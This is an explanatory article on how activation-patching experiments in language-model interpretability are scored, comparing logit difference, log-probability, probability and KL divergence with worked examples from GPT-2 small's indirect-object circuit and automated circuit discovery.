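# Saturation, inhibition and false positives in log-probability and logit-difference metrics for patching language models

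## How patching experiments are scored

Activation patching is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A researcher runs a language model on one input and saves some of its internal activations, the numbers that its parts pass to one another. The researcher then runs the model on a second input, overwrites the matching activations with the saved ones, and measures the change in output. If the output shifts towards the model's output on the first input, the saved activations carried information the behaviour depends on. Some papers call the same procedure causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis.

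To measure the change, the researcher has to reduce the model's output to a number, and several metrics can do this. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the choice of metric can significantly alter what the results seem to show. The risk is greatest in exploratory work, where a researcher patches the parts of a model one at a time to see which ones matter. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scored the same kinds of patch with different metrics and got different lists of important parts.

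### From residual stream to probabilities

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers and sends the vectors through 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

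Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the vector at a position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. After the last layer, the model rescales the total with a layer norm and takes its dot product with one stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, one raw score per token.

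Dot products distribute over addition, so with the rescaling factor held fixed, each logit splits exactly into contributions from every head and every MLP. A head that writes one unit in the direction of "Mary" adds 1 to Mary's logit.

Adding up contributions describes a finished run but does not predict what happens if someone changes it. The essay *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that adding a vector at an early layer changes what all the later layers compute, in non-linear ways. A patched run recomputes everything downstream of the change, which is one reason to patch rather than only add up contributions.

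The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. Writing z_i for the logit of token i, the probability of token c is

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_i)

with the sum over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same constant to all the logits changes no probability, because the constant cancels between top and bottom. Only the gaps between logits matter.

### One experiment, three runs

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object (IO), rather than "John", the subject (S). To do this, it has to detect that John appears twice and output the other name.

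GPT-2 small is good at the task, but how good depends on the score used. Over 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found that it gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time, while the average probability of the indirect object was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. These figures are compatible if accuracy there means that the indirect object is the most probable of all tokens, since the model can rank "Mary" above "John" but below "the".

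A patching experiment needs a second prompt that differs from the first in one key respect. In this example, it is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "John".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the original prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the altered prompt, and the researcher records its output.
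3. In the patched run, the model reads the altered prompt again, but at one chosen place the researcher overwrites its activation with the saved clean one. The rest of the model carries on from there.

"Correct" always refers to the clean prompt, so Mary remains the correct answer even in the corrupted run, where the model rightly gives John a higher probability. The researcher repeats the third step for each place of interest and compares the scores.

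*Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, scores patching by logit difference on eight prompts. On average, the correct name for the clean prompt leads the other name by 3.55 logits in the clean runs and trails it by 3.55 in the corrupted runs. The two averages mirror each other because the corrupted set is the same eight prompts, with each one swapped for its partner. In the early layers, patching the residual stream at the second mention of the subject restores nearly all of the clean behaviour. Around layers 7 and 8 the effect moves to the final token, which suggests that the model transfers the information there at that depth.

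The corrupted prompt determines what such an experiment can find. Both prompts above call for a name, so a head that only makes names more likely has the same effect in both, and patching it changes little. Zhang and Nanda found that patching missed most of the three heads that write the answer when they replaced the second mention of the subject, as here. When they changed the two names in the first clause instead, almost every method found all three.

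In denoising, the researcher copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising does the reverse. The researcher copies corrupted activations into the clean run and checks whether the behaviour degrades, which tests whether the original activations are necessary to maintain it.

Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy example to show that denoising and noising are not symmetric. If a component C needs both A and B, denoising A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, whereas noising either one breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough for C, denoising either one restores the behaviour, whereas noising only one has no effect because the other is still intact.

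### The heads behind the example

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, where a circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections proposed as the mechanism behind a behaviour. They label heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. Four types matter for scoring:

- Name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend from the final token to Mary and copy the name into the output, raising its logit.
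- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) read the second "John" and steer the name movers' attention away from that name.
- Negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to Mary but write the opposite, lowering its logit.
- Backup name movers, eight heads in all, take over the copying if the name movers fail.

S-inhibition heads inhibit attention, whereas "inhibition" in discussions of metrics means lowering a competitor's logit. The end result for John may be similar, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes these heads simply as making the sentence's subject a less likely output.

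The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues speculated that they make the model less confident, which reduces the penalty when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023) shows that both heads suppress a token that the model is already predicting. If 10.7 is disabled, 11.10 often suppresses the token instead.

Backup heads can distort any score because they compensate when other heads are removed. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in GPT-2 small at once, replacing their outputs with averages, and Mary's lead over John fell by only 5%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that after such a removal, the direct contribution of one backup, head 10.6, to Mary's lead rises from 0.07 to 0.21. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models of several families and sizes also compensate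 for lost heads, though incompletely and by amounts that vary considerably between prompts. A small drop after a knockout is therefore weak evidence that a head was not contributing.

The circuit is still a common test bed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which re-examines apparent self-repair, uses it because other researchers had already established each head's role.

### The formulas

Write c for the correct answer, Mary, and w for the wrong one, John. The simplest metric is the logit z_c itself. Its weakness is the arbitrary baseline: a part of the model that raises all the logits together will raise this score without changing the output. The logit difference removes the baseline by subtraction:

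LD = z_c − z_w

Log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of the answer's probability. Taking logs of the softmax formula gives

log p(c) = log [exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_i)] = z_c − log Σ exp(z_i)

The last term is the normaliser. It depends on all the logits in the run, and it is the same whichever token one asks about. Call it N and subtract the logprob of John from that of Mary:

log p(c) − log p(w) = (z_c − N) − (z_w − N) = z_c − z_w

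The difference between two tokens' logprobs equals the difference between their logits. For example, for a sentence about a bottle of milk, the TransformerLens tutorial lists Mary with a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%, and John with a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.54%. The logits differ by 2.74, and the logprobs, −0.36 and −3.09, differ by about the same amount.

The normalisers cancel only when both answers are candidates for the same position. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) patches models that read numbers off bar charts, and it scores answers several tokens long by adding up the logprobs of their tokens. Two such answers share a normaliser at the first token where they differ. After that, each answer's tokens are conditioned on different text, so the normalisers no longer cancel.

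The probability p(c) can be used directly as a score. Some researchers prefer the probability difference, p(c) − p(w), which always lies between −1 and 1. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports it alongside the logit difference for tasks where raw logits could mislead. For tasks with many right answers, such as any year later than a given one, *Beyond Patching* uses the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong answers. The sum p(c) + p(w) is the answer mass, which measures how much of the model's probability the comparison covers.

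Log-odds compare the answer with everything else put together. Dividing p(c) by 1 − p(c) cancels the softmax denominator, which leaves

log [p(c) / (1 − p(c))] = z_c − log Σ exp(z_i), summed over every token except c

The formula is the one for logprob with a single change: the answer no longer counts towards the total that it is measured against.

KL divergence drops the idea of a correct answer and compares whole distributions. With P_clean for the clean run's probabilities and P for those of another run, it is

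KL(P_clean ‖ P) = Σ P_clean(i) × log [P_clean(i) / P(i)]

It is zero only when the two distributions match, so here a lower score means a better recovery.

Rank is the number of tokens that score higher than the correct answer, so the answer has rank 0 when it is the top token. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct answer has rank 0, although some researchers count a success whenever the correct answer scores higher than a chosen wrong answer.

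Most papers then convert the raw score into normalised recovery. For any metric M,

R = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

In denoising, 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. A negative value means the patch made the score worse, and a value above 1 means the patched run scored higher than the clean one. In noising, the same formula gives 1 when the patch has no effect. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow if-then rules, applies this recovery formula to logit differences. It also counts how often a patch flips the answer, but only where the answer mass is at least 0.30.

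### One patch, nine scores

Take an invented vocabulary of four tokens, with these logits in the three runs:

| Run | Mary | John | the | them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Patched | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

For the patched run, the exponentials are 54.60, 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00. Their sum is 78.40, and the logarithm of that is 4.36. Mary's logprob is therefore 4 − 4.36 = −0.36, and the corresponding probability is 54.60 / 78.40 = 0.696. Without Mary, the sum is 23.80 and its logarithm is 3.17, so Mary's log-odds are 4 − 3.17 = 0.83. The same calculation applies to the other runs.

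| Metric | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Normalised recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of Mary | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Logit difference | 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Log-probability | −0.07 | −3.07 | −0.36 | 0.90 |
| Probability | 0.930 | 0.046 | 0.696 | 0.74 |
| Probability difference | 0.884 | −0.884 | 0.440 | 0.75 |
| Log-odds | 2.59 | −3.02 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| KL divergence from clean | 0 | 2.65 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
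| Rank | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The same patch restored two thirds of the behaviour by logit difference, nine tenths by logprob, and all of it by accuracy. Accuracy is fully restored because Mary only has to be the top prediction. The logit difference is still a third of the gap short of the clean run, because Mary leads John by 1 instead of 3. Logprob can rise little further, since increasing Mary's probability from 0.046 to 0.696 added 2.71 and matching the clean run would add only 0.29.

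Heimersheim and Nanda advise using at least one metric that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits, such as logit difference or logprob. Even these two can mislead. Logprob saturates when the model is almost certain of the correct answer, Mary, because it is then just below zero and can hardly rise, even if Mary's logit increases further relative to the others. Logprob also cannot reveal inhibition, because it rises whether a patch raises Mary's logit or lowers those of its competitors. Logit difference can produce a false positive when a patch lowers the logit of the wrong answer, John, without raising Mary's.

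## The case for the logit difference

When metrics disagree about a patch, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) had already recommended it for any task with two competing answers, and the correct answer's logit or logprob for other tasks. The case for the logit difference rests on how a transformer builds its output and on experiments in which Zhang and Nanda compared the metric mainly with probability.

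### Adding up contributions

Let x be the residual stream at the final token after the last layer, and let u_Mary and u_John be the vectors that the model stores for the two names. If the final layer norm left x unchanged, the logit difference would be

LD = u_Mary · x − u_John · x = (u_Mary − u_John) · x

The logit difference would measure how far x extends in one fixed direction and, like a single logit, would split exactly into contributions from the heads and MLPs.

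Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that always lowers the logit of a duplicated name by 1. In the example sentence the duplicated name is John, so the component adds 1 to the logit difference between Mary and John, whether Mary starts three logits behind or five ahead. The change in Mary's probability depends on the baseline. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

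Suppose that the vocabulary contains only Mary and John, and that four components each add 3 to Mary's lead. Together they take it from −6 in the corrupted run to 6 in the clean run. A researcher who patches them in one after another would get these shares of the full recovery, counting a tie as a wrong answer:

| Patch | Mary's lead | Logit difference | Probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
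| First | −6 to −3 | 25% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Second | −3 to 0 | 25% | 45.5% | 0% |
| Third | 0 to 3 | 25% | 45.5% | 100% |
| Fourth | 3 to 6 | 25% | 4.5% | 0% |

The four components contribute equally to the logit difference, but the middle two score ten times as high as the other two under probability, because probability is nearly flat close to 0 and 1. Exploratory patching usually tests each component alone. Every patch then starts from a logit difference of −6, so each component scores 4.5% under probability, which is small enough to overlook.

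Nanda argues that, in practice, even a large partial effect can barely change the probability. Models spread their computation over many parts, so a single patch rarely recovers more than half of the difference in logprob. Nanda guesses that this is why Meng and colleagues had to patch windows of ten layers at once when they traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL in 2022.

Zhang and Nanda patched individual heads in a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions, and flagged any head at a given token position whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they corrupted prompts by swapping a word, they flagged seven heads under logit difference and two under probability. Both lists include heads 3.0 and 3.6, which earlier work had found to move the answer into place. One would expect a metric that registers partial effects to flag more heads, although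 the comparison does not establish that the other five matter.

Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that the logit difference is close to a natural unit for transformers. A component can easily add a fixed amount to Mary's logit lead, but it cannot easily multiply that lead by 1.5 or add 20 percentage points to a probability. They allow for exceptions, such as a component whose output depends on the existing lead. The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, seem to be exceptions of this kind, since they suppress a token the model is already predicting. The logit difference still reflects what these heads write in a particular run, but the amount may change with the baseline.

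### The final layer norm

In reality, the final layer norm does change x. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, s, and applies a learned scale and shift. Only the division is non-linear. Writing d for the direction between the two names, with the learned scale included,

LD = d · (x − mean) / s + constant

However, s depends on everything in the residual stream. If d · (x − mean) is 30, s is 10 and the constant is 0, Mary leads by 3. A patch that adds 10 to d · (x − mean) raises her lead to 4 if s stays at 10, but only to 3.64 if the patch also raises s to 11.

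The change in s depends mainly on the size of the patch. Nanda points out that two unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. By Pythagoras's theorem, adding a perpendicular vector increases the original vector's length by 0.5% if the added vector is a tenth as long, and by 41% if it is equally long. The sum is therefore a good approximation for a typical head but a poor one for a patch that replaces the whole residual stream.

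Nanda encountered this problem while testing attribution patching, a shortcut that uses gradients to estimate the effect of every patch as if the model were linear. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the estimates matched real patches well for single heads but badly for the residual stream. Nanda had expected the residual-stream estimates to be almost perfect near the last layer, where little computation remains, and attributes the failure to the layer norm.

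The layer norm doesn't make a measured logit difference wrong, because a patched run includes it. Only the claim that separate contributions add up is approximate. Wang and colleagues used this approximation when they measured how strongly the name movers write towards each name. They acknowledged that leaving out the layer norm gave numbers on the wrong scale, but found similar correlations with more complicated corrections.

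### Boosts that both names share

The logit of the correct answer is as linear as the logit difference, so linearity alone does not justify the subtraction. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives two further reasons. The first is that a single logit has an arbitrary baseline, which the subtraction removes.

The second reason is that the model has to recognise that the next word should be a name, rather than an article or a pronoun, as well as work out who receives the drink. The components that recognise this should raise the logits for Mary and John about equally, so subtracting one logit from the other removes most of their effect.

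Zhang and Nanda make the same argument with a head that raises the logit of every name. For a worked version, let the logits be 3 for "Mary", 1 for "John", 3 for "the" and 1 for "them", and let a patch switch on a head that adds 2 to both names:

| Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2 | 2 |
| Logit of Mary | 3 | 5 |
| Log-probability of Mary | −0.82 | −0.25 |
| Probability of Mary | 0.44 | 0.78 |
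| Probability difference | 0.38 | 0.67 |

The head contains no information about which name is right, but every metric except the logit difference improves. Even the probability difference rises, because both names gain probability in the same proportion and Mary started with more.

The size of the effect on logprob depends on the answer mass, m, which is the total probability of the two names before the patch. Adding a to both logits multiplies their share of the softmax denominator by exp(a) and leaves the rest alone, so

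change in log p(Mary) = a − log(1 − m + m × exp(a))

In the example, m is 0.5 and a is 2, so logprob rises by 0.57. It would have risen by 1.72 if the names had started with only 5% of the probability, and by 0.009 if they had started with 99%. Shared boosts therefore affect logprob most when the model initially puts most of its probability on tokens other than the candidate answers.

Heimersheim and Nanda call this flaw "unspecificity". They add that the researcher may want this behavior, since a component that makes the model say a name at all contributes to the right answer. It is a flaw only if the researcher is studying how the model chooses between the names.

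When a name should come next in both prompts, patching a name-boosting head changes little under any metric, so the subtraction removes less. The subtraction matters more when the corrupted prompt is random text or the researcher corrupts the input with noise.

A fixed preference for one of the names does not cancel in the same way. According to Nanda, GPT-2 small favours John over Mary by about 1 logit, a third of the typical logit difference of 3. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names reversed removes this bias. Normalised recovery also removes a constant bias, because it subtracts the corrupted score, so the bias mainly distorts raw logit differences.

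### Where GPT-2 XL recalls facts

In their first large comparison, Zhang and Nanda tested whether the choice of metric changes where a behaviour appears to happen. They used 145 pairs of equal-length factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". On average, GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer a probability of 49.0% and a lead of 6.85 logits.

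They corrupted the prompts either by token replacement, which swapped the subject for the one in the paired prompt, or by adding Gaussian noise to the subject's embeddings. They then restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at every token position.

Meng and colleagues had proposed that the model retrieves facts at the last token of the subject. To see how strongly each metric supports this, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at that token and divided by the total for the subject's middle tokens:

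| Corruption | Ratio under probability | Ratio under logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With token replacement, the last token looks more than four times as important as the middle ones when measured by probability, but only slightly more important when measured by logit difference. With noise, the two metrics rank them in opposite orders. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency with other window sizes and in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

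These ratios show that the choice of metric can change the conclusion, but not which conclusion is right. No one had an independent account of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts to check the conclusions against. The indirect-object circuit allowed a better test because Wang and colleagues had already described the role of each head.

### The floor under probability

In the second comparison, Zhang and Nanda looked for the negative name movers, the two heads that lower the correct name's score. They corrupted 500 sentences by replacing the second mention of the subject with the other name, patched each head in turn, and again flagged effects two standard deviations from the mean. They found both heads, 10.7 and 11.10, using logit difference, but only 10.7 using probability.

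The reason is arithmetical. A head's score under probability is

p_patched(Mary) − p_corrupted(Mary)

A probability cannot be negative, so the score cannot fall below −p_corrupted(Mary). Mary's average probability in the corrupted runs was only 0.03, so the lowest possible score was −0.03. Across all heads, the mean score was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, which put the threshold for a negative head at −0.027. To reach it, a patch had to lower Mary's average probability to 0.003. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it missed the threshold even though patching it removed roughly three quarters of Mary's remaining probability.

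If this explanation is right, the negative heads should be easier to find when corruption leaves Mary more probability and harder when it leaves less. The results for the second name and for a complete change of names agree with it:

| Corruption | Mary's probability afterwards | Negative heads found under probability | Under logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the second mention of the subject | 0.13 | Both | Both |
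| Other name in place of the second mention | 0.03 | 10.7 only | Both |
| Three unrelated names throughout | 0.0005 | Neither | Both |

The extra room under noise had a drawback, because probability also marked head 0.10 as harmful when Wang and colleagues had found that it helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the head's normal behaviour by giving it inputs unlike any in training.

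Dividing by the corrupted probability does not solve the problem either. Stolfo and colleagues used such a metric in 2023 to study arithmetic in GPT-J. When Zhang and Nanda tried it with token replacement, they found extremely sharp peaks. They traced these to the denominator, because the correct answer's probability after corruption was usually tiny and dividing by it magnified the differences between layers.

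### Log-probability went untested

Zhang and Nanda recommended the logit difference and advised against probability. Their experiments support the advice against probability more strongly than the recommendation, because they never tested logprob. Probability's lower limit hid the negative heads, but logprob has no lower limit. A fall in probability from 0.03 to 0.008, roughly what head 11.10 caused, lowers logprob by about 1.3. Even an answer with a probability of 0.0005 has a logprob of −7.6, which can keep falling. The case for preferring logit difference to logprob therefore has to rest on linearity and on the cancelling of shared boosts.

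The test on the indirect-object circuit is also partly circular. Wang and colleagues first identified heads 10.7 and 11.10 by their large effect on the logit difference, so we should expect to find them again with the same metric. But they also showed, without using the logit difference, that these heads write against the names they attend to. They passed names through each head's weights with the sign reversed and checked whether the same name came out among the five highest logits. It did 98% of the time for the negative heads and 12% for an average head.

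The logit difference did not reveal every negative effect either. Zhang and Nanda also studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. With token replacement, they identified head 10.7 as negative under KL divergence but not under logit difference or probability. On the indirect-object task, when they changed only the two names in the first clause, they found both negative heads under logit difference but neither under KL divergence.

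All of these experiments used denoising on models of at most 6 billion parameters. They did not test whether a patch can raise the logit difference simply by lowering the wrong answer's logit, a risk that Heimersheim and Nanda later described alongside their recommendation.

### The default since 2023

Others followed the recommendation anyway. *MIB*, the 2025 benchmark, uses the logit difference to score how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. It acknowledges in a footnote that no metric is perfect and cites Zhang and Nanda's empirical evidence for the logit difference.

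Several papers from 2026 adapt the logit difference to tasks with more than two possible answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies models that state their confidence in words, using ten classes such as "Highly likely". Its metric is the logit of the original class minus the mean logit of the other nine. This metric is still linear in the logits, so the argument about adding up contributions still applies.

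In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) study whether a model predicts a noun for a person or for a thing at the end of a sentence like "The bridge was inspected by the". After comparing several metrics, they chose the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of other nouns. This metric weights every noun equally, including those the model would almost never produce. They also used it to select their examples, keeping only the prompt pairs on which it favoured the intended kind of noun in both prompts. This left 45% to 50% of the pairs for each model.

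*Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), which examines moral judgements, sums the probabilities of "Acceptable", "Yes" and their lower-case forms, does the same for "Unacceptable", "No" and theirs, and compares the logs of the two totals. The normaliser still cancels, but the log of a sum is not linear in the logits, so the result no longer splits exactly into contributions. The paper's stated reason for using logs is that the probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1 in 59% of the examples, and shifts in probability are negligible in that range.

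Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, use the original two-answer form for prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They disable heads in Llama 3.1 8B and measure the logit of "Beijing" minus that of "Tokyo". Disabling heads can move probability to unrelated words, and they argue that the logit difference is then less noisy than a probability difference.

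Probability lost to unrelated words can also be a reason to keep a second metric. *Beyond Patching*, from November 2026, adds the probability difference for tasks where neighbouring tokens in the vocabulary take a disproportionate share of the probability, or where that share varies widely between prompts. If one answer leads the other by 2 logits, the logit difference is 2 whether the answers together hold 90% of the model's probability or 1%, while the probability difference is 0.69 in the first case and 0.008 in the second.

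## The case for scoring the answer alone or the whole output

A logit difference compares only two tokens, so it cannot detect probability moving between them and the rest of the vocabulary. Log-probability detects such a shift when it changes the correct answer's probability, and KL divergence detects it for every token.

Suppose that two runs both end with logits of 5 for Mary and 2 for John. The only other token in the vocabulary is "the", with a logit of 2.10 in run A and 7.99 in run B:

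| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Mary | 90.5% | 4.8% |
| Probability of John | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| Probability of "the" | 5% | 95% |
| Logit difference | 3 | 3 |
| Log-probability of Mary | −0.10 | −3.04 |
| KL divergence from run A | 0 | 2.65 |

The names hold 95% of the probability in run A and 5% in run B, yet Mary leads John by the same 3 logits. Mary's share of the answer mass, m, depends only on the logit difference, so her logprob splits into two parts:

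log p(Mary) = log m − log(1 + exp(−LD))

The second part contributes −0.05 in both runs. The first part contributes −0.05 in run A and −3.00 in run B, but the logit difference leaves it out. If we want to know whether the model gives the right answer, run B is a failure that the logit difference doesn't show.

### Log-probability as a measure of performance

Developers pretrain language models by minimising the average of −log p(c), where c is the token that came next in the training text. Logprob is therefore the pretraining loss on a single token with its sign reversed. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it a good metric overall and argue that it matches the intuitive idea of good performance. Logprob measures relative changes in probability, so doubling Mary's probability adds 0.69, whether it rises from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

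Logprob also doesn't require the researcher to choose a wrong answer, which helps when a task has no obvious one. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", a model can copy "ley" from earlier in the sentence, but no particular token competes with it. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) use the negative logprob for this task in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Other tasks have too many wrong answers. In their Python documentation example, the model has to pick one of six argument names, so the researcher would have five wrong answers to choose from.

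The wrong answer in a logit difference often comes from the corrupted prompt, but Gaussian noise produces no second prompt to take one from. When Zhang and Nanda scored noised runs by logit difference, they had to use the wrong answer from the token-replacement prompt.

### Matching the model instead of beating it

Conmy and colleagues argue for using KL divergence in automated circuit discovery. Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph whose edges carry one component's output to another's input. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at the level of detail they use.

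ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the activation from the corrupted run and measures how much this increases the KL divergence between the resulting output and the intact model's output. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. The remaining edges form the proposed circuit.

Other metrics can replace KL divergence in this test, but maximising the logit difference is not the same as matching the model, because a circuit's logit difference can be larger or smaller than the full model's. Dropping the negative name movers can raise the logit difference, so a search that maximises it may remove them even though they are part of how the model works. The resulting circuit can do the task better than the model does. Conmy and colleagues saw values above 15 on the indirect-object task when they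 used the logit difference as the objective, though not in circuits with many edges. They report a value of 4.11 for the full model.

One could instead minimise the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's, but then whether the search keeps an edge depends on what it removed earlier. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.5 and an edge contributes 0.5. If the circuit is at 3, removing the edge widens the gap from 0.5 to 1, so the search keeps it. If the circuit is at 4.5, removing the same edge narrows the gap from 1 to 0.5, so the search deletes it.

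Conmy and colleagues found this approach unstable. During one run of an early version of ACDC, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, against a reference value of 3.55. They also tried removing an edge only if its removal changed the metric slightly in either direction. On the indirect-object task, this worked worse than either KL divergence or maximising the logit difference.

KL divergence cannot overshoot, because it is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match. Its formula also shows how it relates to logprob:

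KL(P_clean ‖ P) = constant − Σ P_clean(i) × log P(i)

KL divergence is a constant that depends only on the clean run, minus the average of every token's patched logprob, weighted by the clean run's probabilities. If the clean run gave Mary all the probability, the constant would be zero and KL divergence would be exactly −log p(Mary). Otherwise, raising Mary's probability above its clean value takes probability from other tokens that were also likely in the clean run, which lowers the average and increases KL divergence.

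### KL divergence against the task's own metric

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with each objective and compared the edges it kept with circuits that researchers had found by hand. They summarised the agreement over many thresholds as the area under a curve of true positives against false positives. An area of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| Task | Task metric | Area with KL divergence | Area with task metric |
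|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Logit difference | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Later year | Probability difference | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| Python documentation | Logit difference | 0.982 | 0.972 |

KL divergence was far better on two tasks and about equal on the third. Conmy and colleagues concluded that it was the "least flawed" metric they tried, but warned that results varied too much between tasks to support a general rule.

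The advantage also depends on the search method. With HISP, an older method that ranks components by their gradients and keeps the highest-ranked ones, the task metric did slightly better on all three tasks, including 0.836 against 0.789 for indirect objects. HISP does not delete edges one after another, so it avoids the instability described above. KL divergence is also at a disadvantage in gradient methods because its gradient is zero where the output already matches the clean run.

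The area under the curve averages over thresholds, so a low area does not rule out a good result at one threshold. In one run on the later-year task, ACDC used the probability difference, which had an area of only 0.461. It kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

On the Python task, a circuit can closely match the published one and still fail at the task. Conmy and colleagues name this task as the exception to KL divergence's good performance, despite the high area. One KL run kept 34 edges and closely reproduced the published circuit, but the result favoured the wrong answer by 1.7 logits, whereas the full model favours the right one by 0.48. The published circuit also favoured the wrong answer, by 1.6. A run that used the logit difference kept 98 edges and favoured the right answer by 0.32. Its KL divergence from the full model was also lower, at 0.67 against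 1.2 for the KL run, although having almost three times as many edges probably helped.

The published circuits are an imperfect standard for the other tasks too. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and lack important ones.

On the indirect-object task, ACDC with KL divergence and a threshold of 0.0575 kept nine heads, all in the published circuit, but neither of the two negative name movers. It recovered those two only when Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to about 0.004, and then it also kept many heads outside the published circuit. With the logit difference, it found neither negative name mover at any threshold. However, Zhang and Nanda found both with either metric when they patched one head at a time after replacing the second mention of the subject. The logit difference can evidently detect these heads, but keeping them does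 not help a search that maximises it.

Researchers still use KL divergence for circuit discovery. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used it to decide which edges to remove when they extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Their main task, continuing a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with D, has no natural wrong answer.

*MechRL* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning agent that removes edges from GPT-2 small and earns a reward based on

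f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL_cut is the divergence after cutting every edge. Some such normalisation is necessary to compare tasks, because a raw KL divergence has no fixed scale. Conmy and colleagues measured 0.44 for the published indirect-object circuit and 0.078 for the published later-year circuit. Without knowing how far each output moves when every edge is cut, one cannot tell which circuit is closer to its model in relative terms.

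### Changes that have nothing to do with the task

Heimersheim and Nanda note that KL divergence penalises deviations in both directions, which helps with negative components. The main objection, which they also note, is that it tracks a lot of variation the researcher may not care about. On the indirect-object task, about half the weight in the KL sum falls on tokens other than the correct name.

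Take a clean run with probabilities of 49% for Mary, 1% for John, 40% for "the" and 10% for "a". If a patch swaps the probabilities of "the" and "a", the KL divergence from the clean run is

0.40 × log(0.40 / 0.10) + 0.10 × log(0.10 / 0.40) = 0.42

That is almost as large as the 0.44 for the published circuit, yet Mary's logprob and its lead over John's are unchanged. An algorithm that minimises KL divergence would tend to preserve the components that choose between the two articles. Some of the undocumented heads that ACDC kept at the low threshold may do this, but Conmy and colleagues did not establish what those heads do.

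Logprob ignores the swap, but unlike the logit difference, neither it nor KL divergence cancels a boost shared by both names. Makou and colleagues acknowledge this as a tradeoff for capturing changes beyond one pair of tokens.

KL divergence can also be hard to interpret when the model is almost certain. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a study of whether models' written reasoning determines their answers, reports unstable KL scores for a model that reinforcement learning had made nearly deterministic. Large values could arise partly because two sharply peaked distributions are hard to compare. The study therefore relies mainly on gradients in such cases.

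### Rounding errors in KL scores

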